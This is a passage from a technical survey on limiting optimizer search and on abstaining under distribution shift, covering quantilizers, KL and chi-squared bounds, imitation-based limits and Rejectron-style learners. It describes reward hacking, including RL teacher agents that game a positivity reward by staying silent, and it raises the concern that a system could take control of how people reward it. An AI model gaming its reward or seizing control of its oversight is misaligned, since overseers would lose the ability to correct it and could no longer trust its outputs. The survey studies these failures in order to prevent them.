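With q = 0.001, the risk is again at most 0.1%. The same reasoning limits any kind of harm. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, explains that picking from the top 10% causes at most 10 times as much harm on average as using the base distribution, and picking from the top 1% at most 100 times as much.

No other strategy with this guarantee achieves a higher average score. All the harm might come from a single plan, so a strategy that keeps the guarantee however harm is distributed can't make any plan more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does. The quantilizer already raises the probability of the highest-scoring plans to that limit.

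Developers who train language models usually rely on a third restriction, KL divergence. The density ratio of an outcome is how many times more likely the optimizer makes it than the base distribution does. KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of this ratio over the outcomes the optimizer produces, and its unit is the nat. Suppose an optimizer has a budget of K nats and returns an accepted breakdown with probability p. Sorting outcomes into "accepted breakdown" and "everything else" can't increase the divergence, so

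p ln(p/a) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − a)) ≤ K.

The sum p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is never below −ln 2, and −(1 − p) ln(1 − a) is never negative. That leaves p ln(1/a) − ln 2 ≤ K, or

p ≤ (K + ln 2)/ln(1/a).

For a budget of 1 nat, this gives 1.69/13.8, or about 12%. Solving the longer inequality directly lowers the figure to 9.5%. An optimizer can reach 9.5% by making accepted breakdowns more likely and everything else slightly less likely.

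### Why a cap protects better than an average

Best-of-N sampling and quantilization both cap the density ratio of each outcome. The cap is 1/q for a quantilizer and N for best-of-N, because an outcome has only N chances to be drawn. A KL budget limits only the average logarithm of the ratio, so a few outcomes can still have very large ratios.

The optimizer that reaches 9.5% makes accepted breakdowns 95,000 times as likely. The logarithm of 95,000 is about 11.5, and it has a weight of 9.5% in the average, so it contributes 1.09 nats. All other outcomes become slightly less likely, which lowers the total to 1 nat. If the log density ratio had to stay below 1 for every outcome, no outcome could become more than 2.7 times as likely, and the risk would be at most 2.7 in a million.

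| Limit on the optimizer | Greatest risk if *a* is 1 in a million | Greatest risk if *a* is 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 plans | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Quantilizer using the top 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Log density ratio of at most 1 for every outcome | 0.0003% | 0.0000003% |
| KL divergence of at most 1 nat | 9.5% | 5.9% |

The last column matters to anyone building a novelty signal. If a signal misses one-thousandth as many breakdowns, *a* falls by a factor of a thousand. The risk falls by the same factor under a cap, but only from 9.5% to 5.9% under a KL budget of 1 nat.

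KL divergence is also a poor measure of how dangerous an optimizer is. When no two plans have the same score, best of N has a divergence of ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 5.9 nats for N = 1,000. Its risk is at most 0.1%, while another optimizer with the same divergence could have a risk of 48%. Guaranteeing a risk of at most 0.1% would require a KL budget of about 0.006 nats, which allows almost no optimization.

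Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use an intermediate measure, the chi-squared divergence. It depends on the average density ratio itself, without the logarithm, so extreme ratios raise it much more than they raise KL. If the average ratio is C, the risk is at most √(Ca), or 0.16% for C = 2.7. They also compare the effects of subtracting a multiple of each divergence from the score. For scores between 0 and 1 and a multiplier of 0.05, the best policy can make some outcomes up to about e^20, or 485 million, times as likely under a KL penalty, but only up to about 20 times as likely under a chi-squared penalty.

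### Heavy-tailed errors

The bounds above concern how often the optimizer returns an accepted breakdown. Many developers also hope that a KL penalty, by keeping the optimizer near the base distribution, will lead it to improve its plans in the intended way. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this hope can fail completely when errors in the score have heavy tails. For any heavy-tailed distribution of scores, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

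For example, suppose the chance that a score exceeds t is 1/t², so one plan in a trillion scores above a million. A policy raises the share of such plans to 1 in 10,000 and otherwise behaves as before. Plans above a million score 2 million on average, so the policy's average score rises by about 200. Its divergence from the original policy is roughly 0.0001 × ln(10^8) − 0.0001, or 0.0017 nats. A higher threshold gives the same gain with an even smaller divergence. With a light tail, where the chance of exceeding t is e^(−t), the same gain would require a divergence of at least 195 nats.

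If those scores are errors, the policy gains almost no true value, because it acts like the base distribution 9,999 times out of 10,000. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". The extreme plans stay rare, so the harm depends on how bad each one is.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that relaxing the KL penalty leads to plans of unlimited true value if true value has no upper limit and errors have light tails and are independent of true value. They think the independence assumption probably fails in practice.

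They then tested which kind of tail real reward models have. A reward model is a network trained on people's judgements to score outputs. One such model, Starling 7B, scored 16,000 outputs of a chat model, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. A search for strings of text with unusually high scores found some, but the chat model would almost never write them. Using the best one 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence from the chat model and raise the average score by only about 0.02. A KL penalty would therefore have worked well against that search. Rewards from other sources may have heavier tails, and capping the reward removes the problem.

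### Why an imitator can't rule out simple behaviour

All these bounds assume that *a* is small in the situation where the optimizer acts. One way to make it small is to use the behaviour of trusted people as the base distribution. Designers can't run an optimizer against real people's probabilities, so they train a model to imitate those people and measure divergence from the model.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that limiting an optimizer's divergence from an imitator of a trusted person, instead of from the person, can remove the protection. If the person would never take some action but the imitator gives it a probability of 1%, an optimizer that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

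The main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, which treats every computer program as a hypothesis about how the person behaves. Each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's initial weight. The imitator updates the weights as it observes the person and then averages the hypotheses' predictions.

Suppose an event E now happens for the first time. For any target value v below the best that is achievable, the theorem guarantees a policy that does better than v and diverges from the imitator by at most

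Δ = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) bits

over the rest of the planning period. A bit is about 0.69 nats. K stands for Kolmogorov complexity, U is the optimizer's objective, and ξ is the probability that the idealized predictor gave to the history so far. The constant d covers the code for a search procedure and is small. The amount of training data doesn't appear in the formula.

The proof works like this:

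1. Take any program that predicts the person's behaviour. Write a second program that behaves identically until E happens and then follows a near-optimal policy for U.
2. The second program is at most Δ bits longer, so its initial weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first.
3. Both programs make the same predictions until E happens, so no data from before E can change their relative weights.
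4. When E happens, the programs that switch hold at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the total weight. The imitator therefore makes every course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times as likely as the near-optimal policy does.
5. The density ratio between that policy and the imitator never exceeds 2^Δ, so the KL divergence is at most Δ bits.

If Δ is 20 bits, the policy uses at most 14 nats of its budget, however long it runs. An optimizer can also follow the imitator until E happens, which uses none of its budget. Since it looks for the best policy its budget allows, it will do at least as well as the policy in the theorem. Cohen and colleagues worry about systems that could get the highest reward only by taking control of how people reward them. Such a system could do so within its budget even if nobody in the training data would behave that way.

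More data helps only by making new events harder to describe, because the simple ones have already happened. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* illustrates this by comparing the simplest unprecedented event in a reader's past month with the simplest in the second month of the reader's life. But in Proposition 2, Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses the passing of time as the event, since even an extremely distant step, such as step 10^100, can be written in a few characters.

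This argument still partly applies to a cap on the density ratio. If the imitator gave the switching programs exactly a 2^(−20) share, a cap of 1,000 would limit the policy's probability to about 0.1%. But the theorem gives only a minimum for that share, which may be much larger. Tests in familiar situations can't measure it, because the switching programs behave normally there.

### The silent teacher

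Solomonoff induction is impossible to compute, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in conversation with a student. Mixtral, an open-weight model, wrote the student's lines and also served as the base policy for the teacher's lines. A second model rated how positive each of the student's replies was, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the agent's reward. Conversations ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

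The agent's design guaranteed that its KL divergence from Mixtral stayed within a fixed budget for the whole conversation. Three runs had a budget of 20 nats and four had 10. Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent had not learned to earn nearly as much reward as the others.

The agents learned to stay silent because a silent teacher tended to get an empty reply from the student, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. The 20-nat agents also dropped the blank lines between turns, which left room for more replies and so more reward. Both kinds of agent used most of their budget early on. Once the transcript contained a few empty lines, Mixtral predicted more of them, so staying silent used almost no more of the budget.

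An agent that always did one thing could stay within the 10-nat budget only if the base policy did that thing in at least one of every e^10 (about 22,000) conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. The agents were therefore probably within budget relative to the base policy, but over it relative to how people actually behave.

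GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and rated the base model's teacher better than that of the agents with a 20-nat divergence budget in 88.7% of pairs, and better than that of the 10-nat agents in 84.7%. It preferred the 10-nat agents to the 20-nat agents in 82.3%. Doubling the length of the conversations without changing the budget halved the divergence per token, but the share of silent turns stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents. Developers who limit divergence per token may therefore underestimate how much an agent can change.

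The experiment supports the part of the argument about simplicity, since the agents easily steered an imitator into simple behaviour that people rarely show. It doesn't support the claim that near-optimal policies are simple in general, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. The result also wasn't dangerous, and both Mixtral and the training method were too weak to test the theorem itself.

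### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the average over hypotheses with a minimum. They use an imitator that Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda designed earlier, which keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the set gives it.

Suppose three hypotheses remain. They give action A probabilities of 70%, 80% and 60%, action B 30%, 19% and 38%, and action C 0%, 1% and 2%. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any hypothesis gives it, which is 60% for A, 19% for B and 0% for C. These add up to 79%, and the imitator asks a person what to do the remaining 21% of the time. An optimizer with a finite KL budget can never choose C, because the imitator gives C a probability of zero.

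If the true description of the person is in the set, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the person does. Divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as divergence from the person, so the budget is at least as strict as one measured against the person. A large enough set contains the true description with high probability if that description was among the original hypotheses. Requests for help also become rare, since the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum over an infinite lifetime.

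*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies the same kind of caution to an agent's beliefs about the world. The agent collects models of its environment, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, such as 95%. It then picks the policy whose worst result across those models is best. When a human mentor seems likely to do considerably better than that worst result, the agent lets the mentor act.

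The guarantee covers any event in a class that the designers choose, including events they never thought to list. With probability as close to 1 as they like, the agent never causes such an event unless the mentor has already caused it. The switching programs from the 2024 theorem help the designers here. Past data can't rule out a world in which all reward stops once the event occurs, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids the event.

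Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its requests for help fall towards zero. They assume that the true environment is among the agent's models and that real rewards never drop to zero.

Nobody can run either system as defined, because the calculations are intractable. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate the pessimistic imitator. They hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, since the ensemble might leave out the one hypothesis that matters. They also accept that any method of keeping a system close to human behaviour may prevent some superhuman performance.

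### Measuring the base rate

Even without an unusual event, *a* is hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that it is below one in a million, testers would need to sample about 3 million plans and find no accepted breakdowns. To recognize breakdowns that the signal missed, they would also need a better way of judging plans than the signal itself. And the result would apply only to situations like those in the test, while the signal is meant for unfamiliar ones.

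Risk also accumulates over decisions, reaching up to 63% for 1,000 decisions that each take the best of 1,000 samples. Density ratios also multiply across steps. If a quantilizer picks each of 20 steps from the top half of the options, it can make a particular sequence about a million (2^20) times as likely. This matters when each step is harmless but the combination is not, as when a system writes a dangerous program one ordinary line at a time.

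MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games for this kind of reason. A designer can apply the limit to whole sequences, but then has to rank them. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to multi-step processes with finitely many states and gives a polynomial-time algorithm. It generalizes a version for repeated games that assumes the hidden harms of different steps are independent, which isn't true of the dangerous program.

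This approach is also weak when ordinary actions already have very good or very bad effects. Limiting harm to 100 times the usual level gives little protection if the usual harm is high and people accept it only because the benefits are equally large.

### What a limited search gives up

A cap that keeps out accepted breakdowns also keeps out good plans that are just as rare. Suppose an excellent plan has probability *g* under the base distribution. To return it reliably, the optimizer needs a density ratio of about 1/*g*, and the bound on risk becomes *a*/*g*. If *g* is one in a billion and *a* is one in a million, a search wide enough to find the excellent plan would come across about 1,000 accepted breakdowns. Limited search is therefore most useful when accepted breakdowns are much rarer than the plans people want, which a better novelty signal can help achieve.

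Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three computer games with deliberately flawed scores. One game rewarded a simulated one-legged robot for leaning forward, although the true goal was to hop forward without falling. An ordinary optimizer leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers imitated the highest-scoring share of human demonstrations and did better than the optimizer on the true goal in all three games.

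A quantilizer using the top 1% did much better than plain imitation in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. Carey proves that the guarantee requires an upper limit on how far the score can underestimate true performance. If the error has no limit in either direction, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

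Language models offer more evidence, because developers often use best-of-N sampling with a reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking as the point beyond which true reward falls while the measured score and the KL divergence keep rising.

Huang and colleagues explain why this happens. Best-of-N makes each output at most N times as likely, so if the reward model's typical error on ordinary outputs is e, its average error on the selected output can grow to about e√N. If e is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average error can reach 0.1 when N is 100 and 1, the entire scale, when N is 10,000. They prove that in some problems the loss does grow with √N, apart from logarithmic factors. If N is too small, though, the sample is unlikely to contain a good output.

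Huang and colleagues' cautious alternative to best-of-N uses the chi-squared penalty, so one setting controls caution and another controls computation. True performance then never drops below a guaranteed level, however many outputs the system samples. In tests on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 8,192 samples per question, the cautious method helped mainly when the reward model was weak. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered the accuracy of the language model Phi-3-Mini by 5.6%, while the cautious method raised it by 0.9%, within the margin of error. With the strongest, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the cautious method by 12.4%.

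In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) replace the penalty on divergence with a novelty signal. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical outputs. Its predictions are worse on unusual outputs, so they subtract the prediction error from the score. The table shows the percentage of a small Llama model's answers that are correct, first at the best number of samples and then at 512.

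| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model minus novelty | Lowest novelty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard, other reasoning | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty reduced the decline on all three sets, although Yu and colleagues had trained the small network only on GSM8K. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model worked best, which suggests that using its scores did harm there. In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. Yu and colleagues think the signal probably detected the missing format. It might have missed a wrong answer in the right format.

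In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) judge outputs by how often they win a pairwise comparison instead of by average reward. Plain best-of-N still fails on this measure because of reward hacking, but Sriraman and Block give a simple variant that provably avoids it.

A designer who uses plain best-of-N needs to know where the turning point is, but can't find it from average accuracy. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves that the value of one more sample depends almost entirely on how true quality changes near the top 1/N of scores. For N = 1,000, a test set of 10,000 outputs contains only about ten from that region.

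## Judging cases after the optimizer has chosen them

A designer can also protect a signal without limiting the optimizer's search, by deciding which cases to refuse only after the optimizer has chosen them. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) prove in *Beyond Perturbations* that a learner can do this with few errors and few needless refusals, even if an adversary with unlimited computing power picks the test cases and knows the training data, the classifier and the learner's code.

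The moves come in this order:

1. The learner trains an ordinary classifier on labelled familiar cases.
2. The adversary receives a batch of new familiar cases and replaces as many of them as it likes with anything at all.
3. The learner examines the whole batch, without labels, and chooses a region of inputs to reject, meaning that it abstains there. It classifies everything outside that region.

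The adversary can predict even the third step, because the algorithm deterministically maps each batch to one region. The guarantee holds without secrecy because the rejected region depends on the batch, so the adversary can't exploit a blind spot heavily without affecting what the learner rejects.

### Repeating a single error

If a signal scores each input separately, an adversary needs only one input that the signal accepts and the classifier gets wrong. The adversary can then fill the whole batch with near-copies of that input. The signal flags none of them because each looks as ordinary as the first, although a thousand near-identical inputs would look very suspicious as a group.

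Goldwasser and colleagues use intervals on a line to illustrate the value of a batch. Suppose a machine fails whenever its pressure is within some unknown interval, and a learner has 1,000 training readings, none of them from a failure. These readings divide the line into 1,001 gaps, counting the two ends. The failure interval must lie inside one gap, but it could be any of them. A signal that judges each reading separately can't rule out failure unless it flags every reading that wasn't in the training data.

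With a batch of 1,000 new readings, the learner can reject every gap that contains more than 20 of them and predict "no failure" elsewhere. It then makes at most 20 errors, because the failure interval fits inside one gap. If nobody has tampered with the batch, the old and new readings are randomly interleaved, and the chance that any gap contains more than 20 new ones is below 1 in 2,000. If an adversary finds a reading that causes failure and repeats it 500 times, all 500 land in one gap, which the learner rejects.

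The problem is easier if the training data include some failures. These locate part of the interval, leaving uncertainty only in the two gaps, one on each side, between the outermost known failure and the nearest normal reading. The learner can avoid all errors by rejecting readings in those gaps.

### PQ learning and the Rejectron algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues call the general version of this task PQ learning. P is the distribution of training cases and Q is the distribution of test cases, which can be anything. The learner receives labelled cases from P and unlabelled cases from Q. It must produce a classifier and a rejected region such that, with high probability,

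Pr[a case from P is rejected] + Pr[a case from Q is accepted and misclassified] ≤ ε.

The first term is the false alarm rate. The second is the rate of accepted breakdowns, if we define a breakdown as a case where the classifier no longer gives the true label.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, assumes that the true labelling belongs to a known class of possible classifiers. It works as follows:

1. Choose a classifier *h* from the class that fits all the training labels. Start by accepting every input.
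2. Among the classifiers that also fit all the training labels, find the one that disagrees with *h* on the most accepted cases in the batch.
3. If it disagrees on more than a share ε of the batch, reject every input on which the two disagree, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, stop.

The true labelling is one of the classifiers that step 2 considers. If *h* mislabelled accepted cases making up more than a share ε of the batch, the true labelling would disagree with it on those cases, and the algorithm would not have stopped. So the accepted cases that *h* gets wrong make up at most a share ε of the batch, whatever the adversary put in it.

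False alarms are rare for another reason. Every classifier Rejectron uses agrees with *h* on the training data, so Rejectron never rejects a training case. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, and a few classifiers are enough to describe the rejected region. A rule this simple that rejects none of a large training set will rarely reject new cases from the same distribution.

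The learner can carry out step 2 with ordinary classifier training. With n training cases, it builds an artificial dataset in which each training case appears n + 1 times with its usual label, and each accepted case from the batch appears once with the opposite of *h*'s label. It then trains a classifier to make as few errors as possible on this dataset. Getting one training case wrong adds more errors than getting the entire batch wrong, so the classifier fits the training data first and then disagrees with *h* on as many accepted cases as it can.

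### How much data the guarantee needs

The bounds depend on the class's VC dimension, d, which measures its flexibility. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Intervals have d = 2 because any interval that contains the outer two of three points must also contain the middle one.

If the training set and the batch each contain n cases, the share of errors is at most ε and the false alarm rate is at most about

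(2d / nε) · log₂(2n).

Lowering ε reduces the first bound but raises the second. The two bounds are equal when ε is around √(d/n), apart from logarithmic factors. For d = 10 and n = 10,000, √(d/n) is about 3%, but the logarithmic factor in the theorem raises the bound to about 17%. If a designer set ε to 5%, the theorem would guarantee at most 57% false alarms. These are worst-case figures, and a learner may do much better on real data.

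Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some classes no learner can keep the expected total of errors and false alarms below a constant multiple of √(d/n), even with unlimited unlabelled cases. When test cases come from the training distribution, ordinary learning has an error rate of around d/n, or 0.1% in the example before logarithmic factors, so protecting against every possible change in the test cases can mean accepting a higher total of errors and false alarms.

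Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, avoid this cost by measuring success differently. They charge a fixed price for each abstention and choose abstentions to minimize the worst total loss under any labelling that fits the training data. If an abstention costs a tenth as much as an error and the adversary replaces 5% of the batch, their bound for the same d and n is

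0.1 × 5% + (2d / n) · log₂(2n) ≈ 0.5% + 2.9% = 3.4%,

plus a tiny term for the required confidence. The first part is what the learner would pay if someone told it exactly which cases the adversary had replaced.

### The handwriting experiment

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified method on images of eight lower-case letters. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images. For each letter, the adversary found one image that the classifier got wrong and made 3,000 copies, changing a single pixel slightly in each. Half of the test set was these copies, and the rest was ordinary letters.

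The comparison method was SelectiveNet, then a leading method for abstaining on one image at a time. It rejected 24% of the test set, hardly more than the 21% of familiar letters it rejected, and its error rate was 77%. The simplified batch method trained a model to tell the training images from the test images, then rejected images that clearly looked like test images. With a suitable threshold, its false alarm rate and error rate were both low.

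SelectiveNet did very well in a second test, where the unusual half of the images were capital letters instead of repeated errors. The images it rejected, 46% of the test set, were almost all capitals, and its error rate was 0.8%. Judging images one at a time was therefore enough when nobody had chosen the unusual images to exploit the classifier.

The adversary in this experiment was much weaker than the one in the theorem, since it just repeated one mistake per letter. A cleverer adversary could spread its errors thinly among ordinary cases. The theorem covers that strategy for Rejectron, but the experiment didn't test it.

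### When the concept itself changes

The guarantee assumes that the true labelling stays the same and belongs to the known class. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of detecting illegal explicit images. Under US law, whether an image is illegal depends only on the image itself, so its true label stays the same unless the law changes.

Some concept breakdowns satisfy both assumptions. In the toy case of happy and sad faces, "smiling" and "captioned happy" both fit the training labels. If the class contains both rules and a batch arrives full of unsmiling faces captioned "happy", Rejectron will find that the rules disagree and reject those pictures, without knowing which rule is right. But if the class leaves out the rule people care about, the proof no longer applies, just as Armstrong's detector fails when its list of candidate rewards is incomplete.

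The case of the heart transplant patient violates the assumptions more seriously, because no labelling based on the traditional signs classifies both that patient and the dead correctly. The theorem also doesn't cover a dispute over what "death" should mean, because it requires one true labelling to count errors against.

Even a small mismatch substantially weakens what a learner can guarantee. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best classifier in the class errs on a share η of both the training and the test cases, no learner can guarantee that the error rate and the false alarm rate are both below √(η/8). This limit is 3.5% when η is 1% and 10% when η is 8%. A version of Rejectron comes close to it.

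### What an unlimited adversary can still do

The adversary can force the learner to reject almost everything. If it replaces the whole batch with cases unlike any in training, abstaining on all of them is the correct response. The formal bound is

rejection rate on Q ≤ rejection rate on P + total variation distance between P and Q.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the smallest share of cases that would have to change to turn one into the other. If an optimizer invents every plan itself, the distance may be close to 1, and the system the optimizer serves might never act.

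The theorem also protects ordinary cases less when the adversary replaces most of the batch, because it limits false alarms to a share ε of the whole batch. If ε is 17% and the adversary leaves only a tenth of the cases unchanged, the learner could reject every unchanged case without violating the bound.

This approach gives a better bound when the optimizer's search is limited. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for cases that Q makes at most Λ times as likely as P does, the rejection rate is at most Λ times the rate on P. For best-of-10 sampling, Λ is 10, so a learner that trained on plans from the base distribution and has a false alarm rate of 1% will reject at most 10% of the optimizer's plans.

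A more serious weakness is that the error bound limits the share of errors in a batch but doesn't guarantee that the highest-scoring member is safe. Suppose an optimizer submits 10,000 candidate plans for one decision and the learner guarantees at most 3% errors. Up to 300 of the accepted plans may then be breakdowns. If the system carries out the highest-scoring accepted plan, the optimizer in effect chooses after the learner has judged, and it may well choose one of those 300. The batch should instead contain final choices, such as one plan from each of 10,000 separate decisions. Even then, up to 300 of the choices could be breakdowns, which is too many if a single one would be a catastrophe.

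The optimizer also acts last if the designer keeps using an old rejected region. The guarantee covers future cases from the same distribution Q, but an optimizer that has seen the region can change Q. The region is then a fixed signal like any other, and the learner needs a new batch of cases to update it.

Actions therefore have to wait until the learner has judged a complete batch. Goldwasser and colleagues note that judging late can still be useful. A website can check each day's images at night and remove the ones it shouldn't have accepted, and doctors would benefit from discovering a cluster of strange lung scans even after the event. Late judgement is little help with plans whose effects are irreversible.

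Small batches may be enough for a cruder warning. In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) point out that Rejectron handles only two labels, needs an artificial dataset that grows with the square of the training set's size, and has no protection against overfitting. Their test, Detectron, trains classifiers to agree with a deployed model on its training data but disagree with it on the new batch. If they disagree much more easily than similar classifiers do on a familiar batch, the new data have probably changed in a way that affects the model's performance. Detectron outperformed earlier tests on image and tabular data, particularly with as few as ten new cases. It warns about the batch but does not bound how many accepted cases are wrong.

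### Making the algorithms efficient

Rejectron repeatedly calls a procedure that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on any dataset. That task is NP-hard for many simple classes of classifiers, so no efficient method exists for them unless P = NP. Developers can substitute ordinary neural network training, but they lose the guarantee.

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) makes the task easier by letting the learner reject a whole batch of test examples. The learner must accept if the test and training distributions are the same, and whenever it accepts, its classifier must have a low error rate on the test distribution. One of the paper's algorithms compares simple averages between the batch and the training distribution, such as the mean of each feature and of each product of two features. It rejects the batch if any of them differ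 too much. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training data and uses the polynomial's sign as the label.

This runs efficiently for several standard classes when the training data follow a bell curve or consist of uniformly random bits. But an adversary can exploit a rule that rejects whole batches. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) observes that a tiny change can make the earlier algorithms reject everything. It presents versions that tolerate moderate changes, along with the first efficient PQ learners for such training data.

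*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) extends efficient PQ learning to more complex concepts. The algorithm first learns a classifier. Then, among inputs that the classifier labels the same way, it looks for a polynomial that takes much larger values on the batch than on the training data. It rejects the inputs where the polynomial takes extreme values, and repeats. Each round removes a much larger share of the batch than of the training data.

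One application is to rules in the form of a list of alternatives, such as "fever and cough, or rash and no fever". With d yes-or-no features and s alternatives, the running time falls from about d^√s to about d^(log² s), ignoring constants and smaller factors. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also improve the guarantee for an imperfect fit. If the best rule errs on 0.1% of both training and test cases, and the learner may reject 5% of familiar cases, the bound on accepted errors is

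0.1% + (0.1% + 0.1%) / 0.05 = 4.1%,

plus a term that shrinks with more data.

All these algorithms need training data with a known, convenient distribution. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) show in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that some such assumption is probably necessary. They prove that without one, rejecting whole batches is no easier than rejecting individual cases, up to a polynomial factor in running time. Their method takes the difference from the training data that led a learner to reject a batch, and amplifies it until it shows which regions to reject. An efficient learner that works without such an assumption, even just for halfspaces, where a flat boundary separates the two labels, would therefore also solve a long-standing open problem about learning lists of alternatives. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning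 with Distribution Shift* (2026) connects learners of this kind to testing whether two distributions are the same.

Klivans, Patel and their co-workers get around the obstacle by letting the learner choose inputs and get their true labels, for instance from a person, before the test cases arrive. The learner uses these labels to estimate the direction of the boundary very precisely, and accepts only inputs so far from the estimated boundary that the remaining uncertainty can't change their label. It then rescales the remaining familiar cases and repeats the process until it covers nearly all of them.

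The learner can set this rule before the optimizer acts, because the rule doesn't depend on the batch. For halfspaces, a useful fixed signal can therefore classify every case it accepts correctly, even against an unlimited optimizer. This requires a very strong assumption, that a flat boundary in the measured features divides sound cases from breakdowns. Someone must also be able to label any input correctly, including very strange ones.

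### Judging cases as they arrive

Many systems have to respond to each case before the next one appears. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) introduced a model of this. In each round, the learner receives either a new case of a familiar kind or one inserted by an adversary, without being told which. It predicts a label or abstains, and then learns the true label. Every wrong prediction counts against it, but an abstention counts only if the case was of the familiar kind.

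If the learner knows the distribution of familiar cases, it can keep the expected total of mistakes and wrongful abstentions to around d² log T. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proves that if the learner doesn't know the distribution, an adversary can force that total up to around √T, even when d is 1.

Their proof works roughly like this for a million rounds. The adversary divides them into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 rounds. Within a block, each case is one of 1,000 options, and only one option has the label "yes". One block, chosen at random, contains the genuine familiar cases, and the adversary inserted the cases in all the other blocks. Until the "yes" option has appeared, predicting "no" is wrong with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Abstaining counts against the learner if the block is the genuine one, which also has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Information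 from one block doesn't help the learner in the next, so its expected number of errors over the million rounds is in the hundreds whatever it does.

Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, show that for any α between 0 and 1, some adversary forces a learner into either at least T^α/32 expected mistakes or at least T^(1−α)/2 expected wrongful abstentions over T rounds. With a million rounds and α = 1/3, a learner that guarantees fewer than about 3 expected mistakes must risk at least 5,000 expected wrongful abstentions.

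Yu and Blanchard also give an algorithm that works for every class with a finite VC dimension, with a total of around T^(3/4), assuming the adversary fixes its cases in advance. An optimizer that adjusts its next plans after seeing which earlier ones a signal flagged is harder to handle, and their guarantee covers it only for classes with extra structure, such as linear classifiers. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) has since given new algorithms for known and unknown distributions and extended the lower bound to classes with larger d.

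The main difficulty in applying these results to concept breakdowns is feedback. In the standard model, the learner learns the true label after every round, and in a variant, whenever it makes a prediction. A system that acts on its predictions might learn the true label only through the harm a mistake causes.

### Stopping partway through a task

An agent on a long task has to decide at every step whether its training still applies. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to this problem. The learner imitates an expert, such as a skilled driver. It has recordings of the expert's situations and actions from a training environment. From the test environment, where actions have different effects, it has recordings of only the situations, like dashcam footage that doesn't show the steering. The learner should rarely stop in the training environment, and it should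 do about as well as the expert in the test environment until it stops.

Running Rejectron separately at each step would require a number of recordings that grows with the square of the task's length. SeqRejectron, by Goel and colleagues, avoids this by judging whole stretches of behaviour. It picks one policy that fits the expert's recorded actions and a small set of others that also fit, called validators. The agent follows the first policy until a validator would act differently, and then stops.

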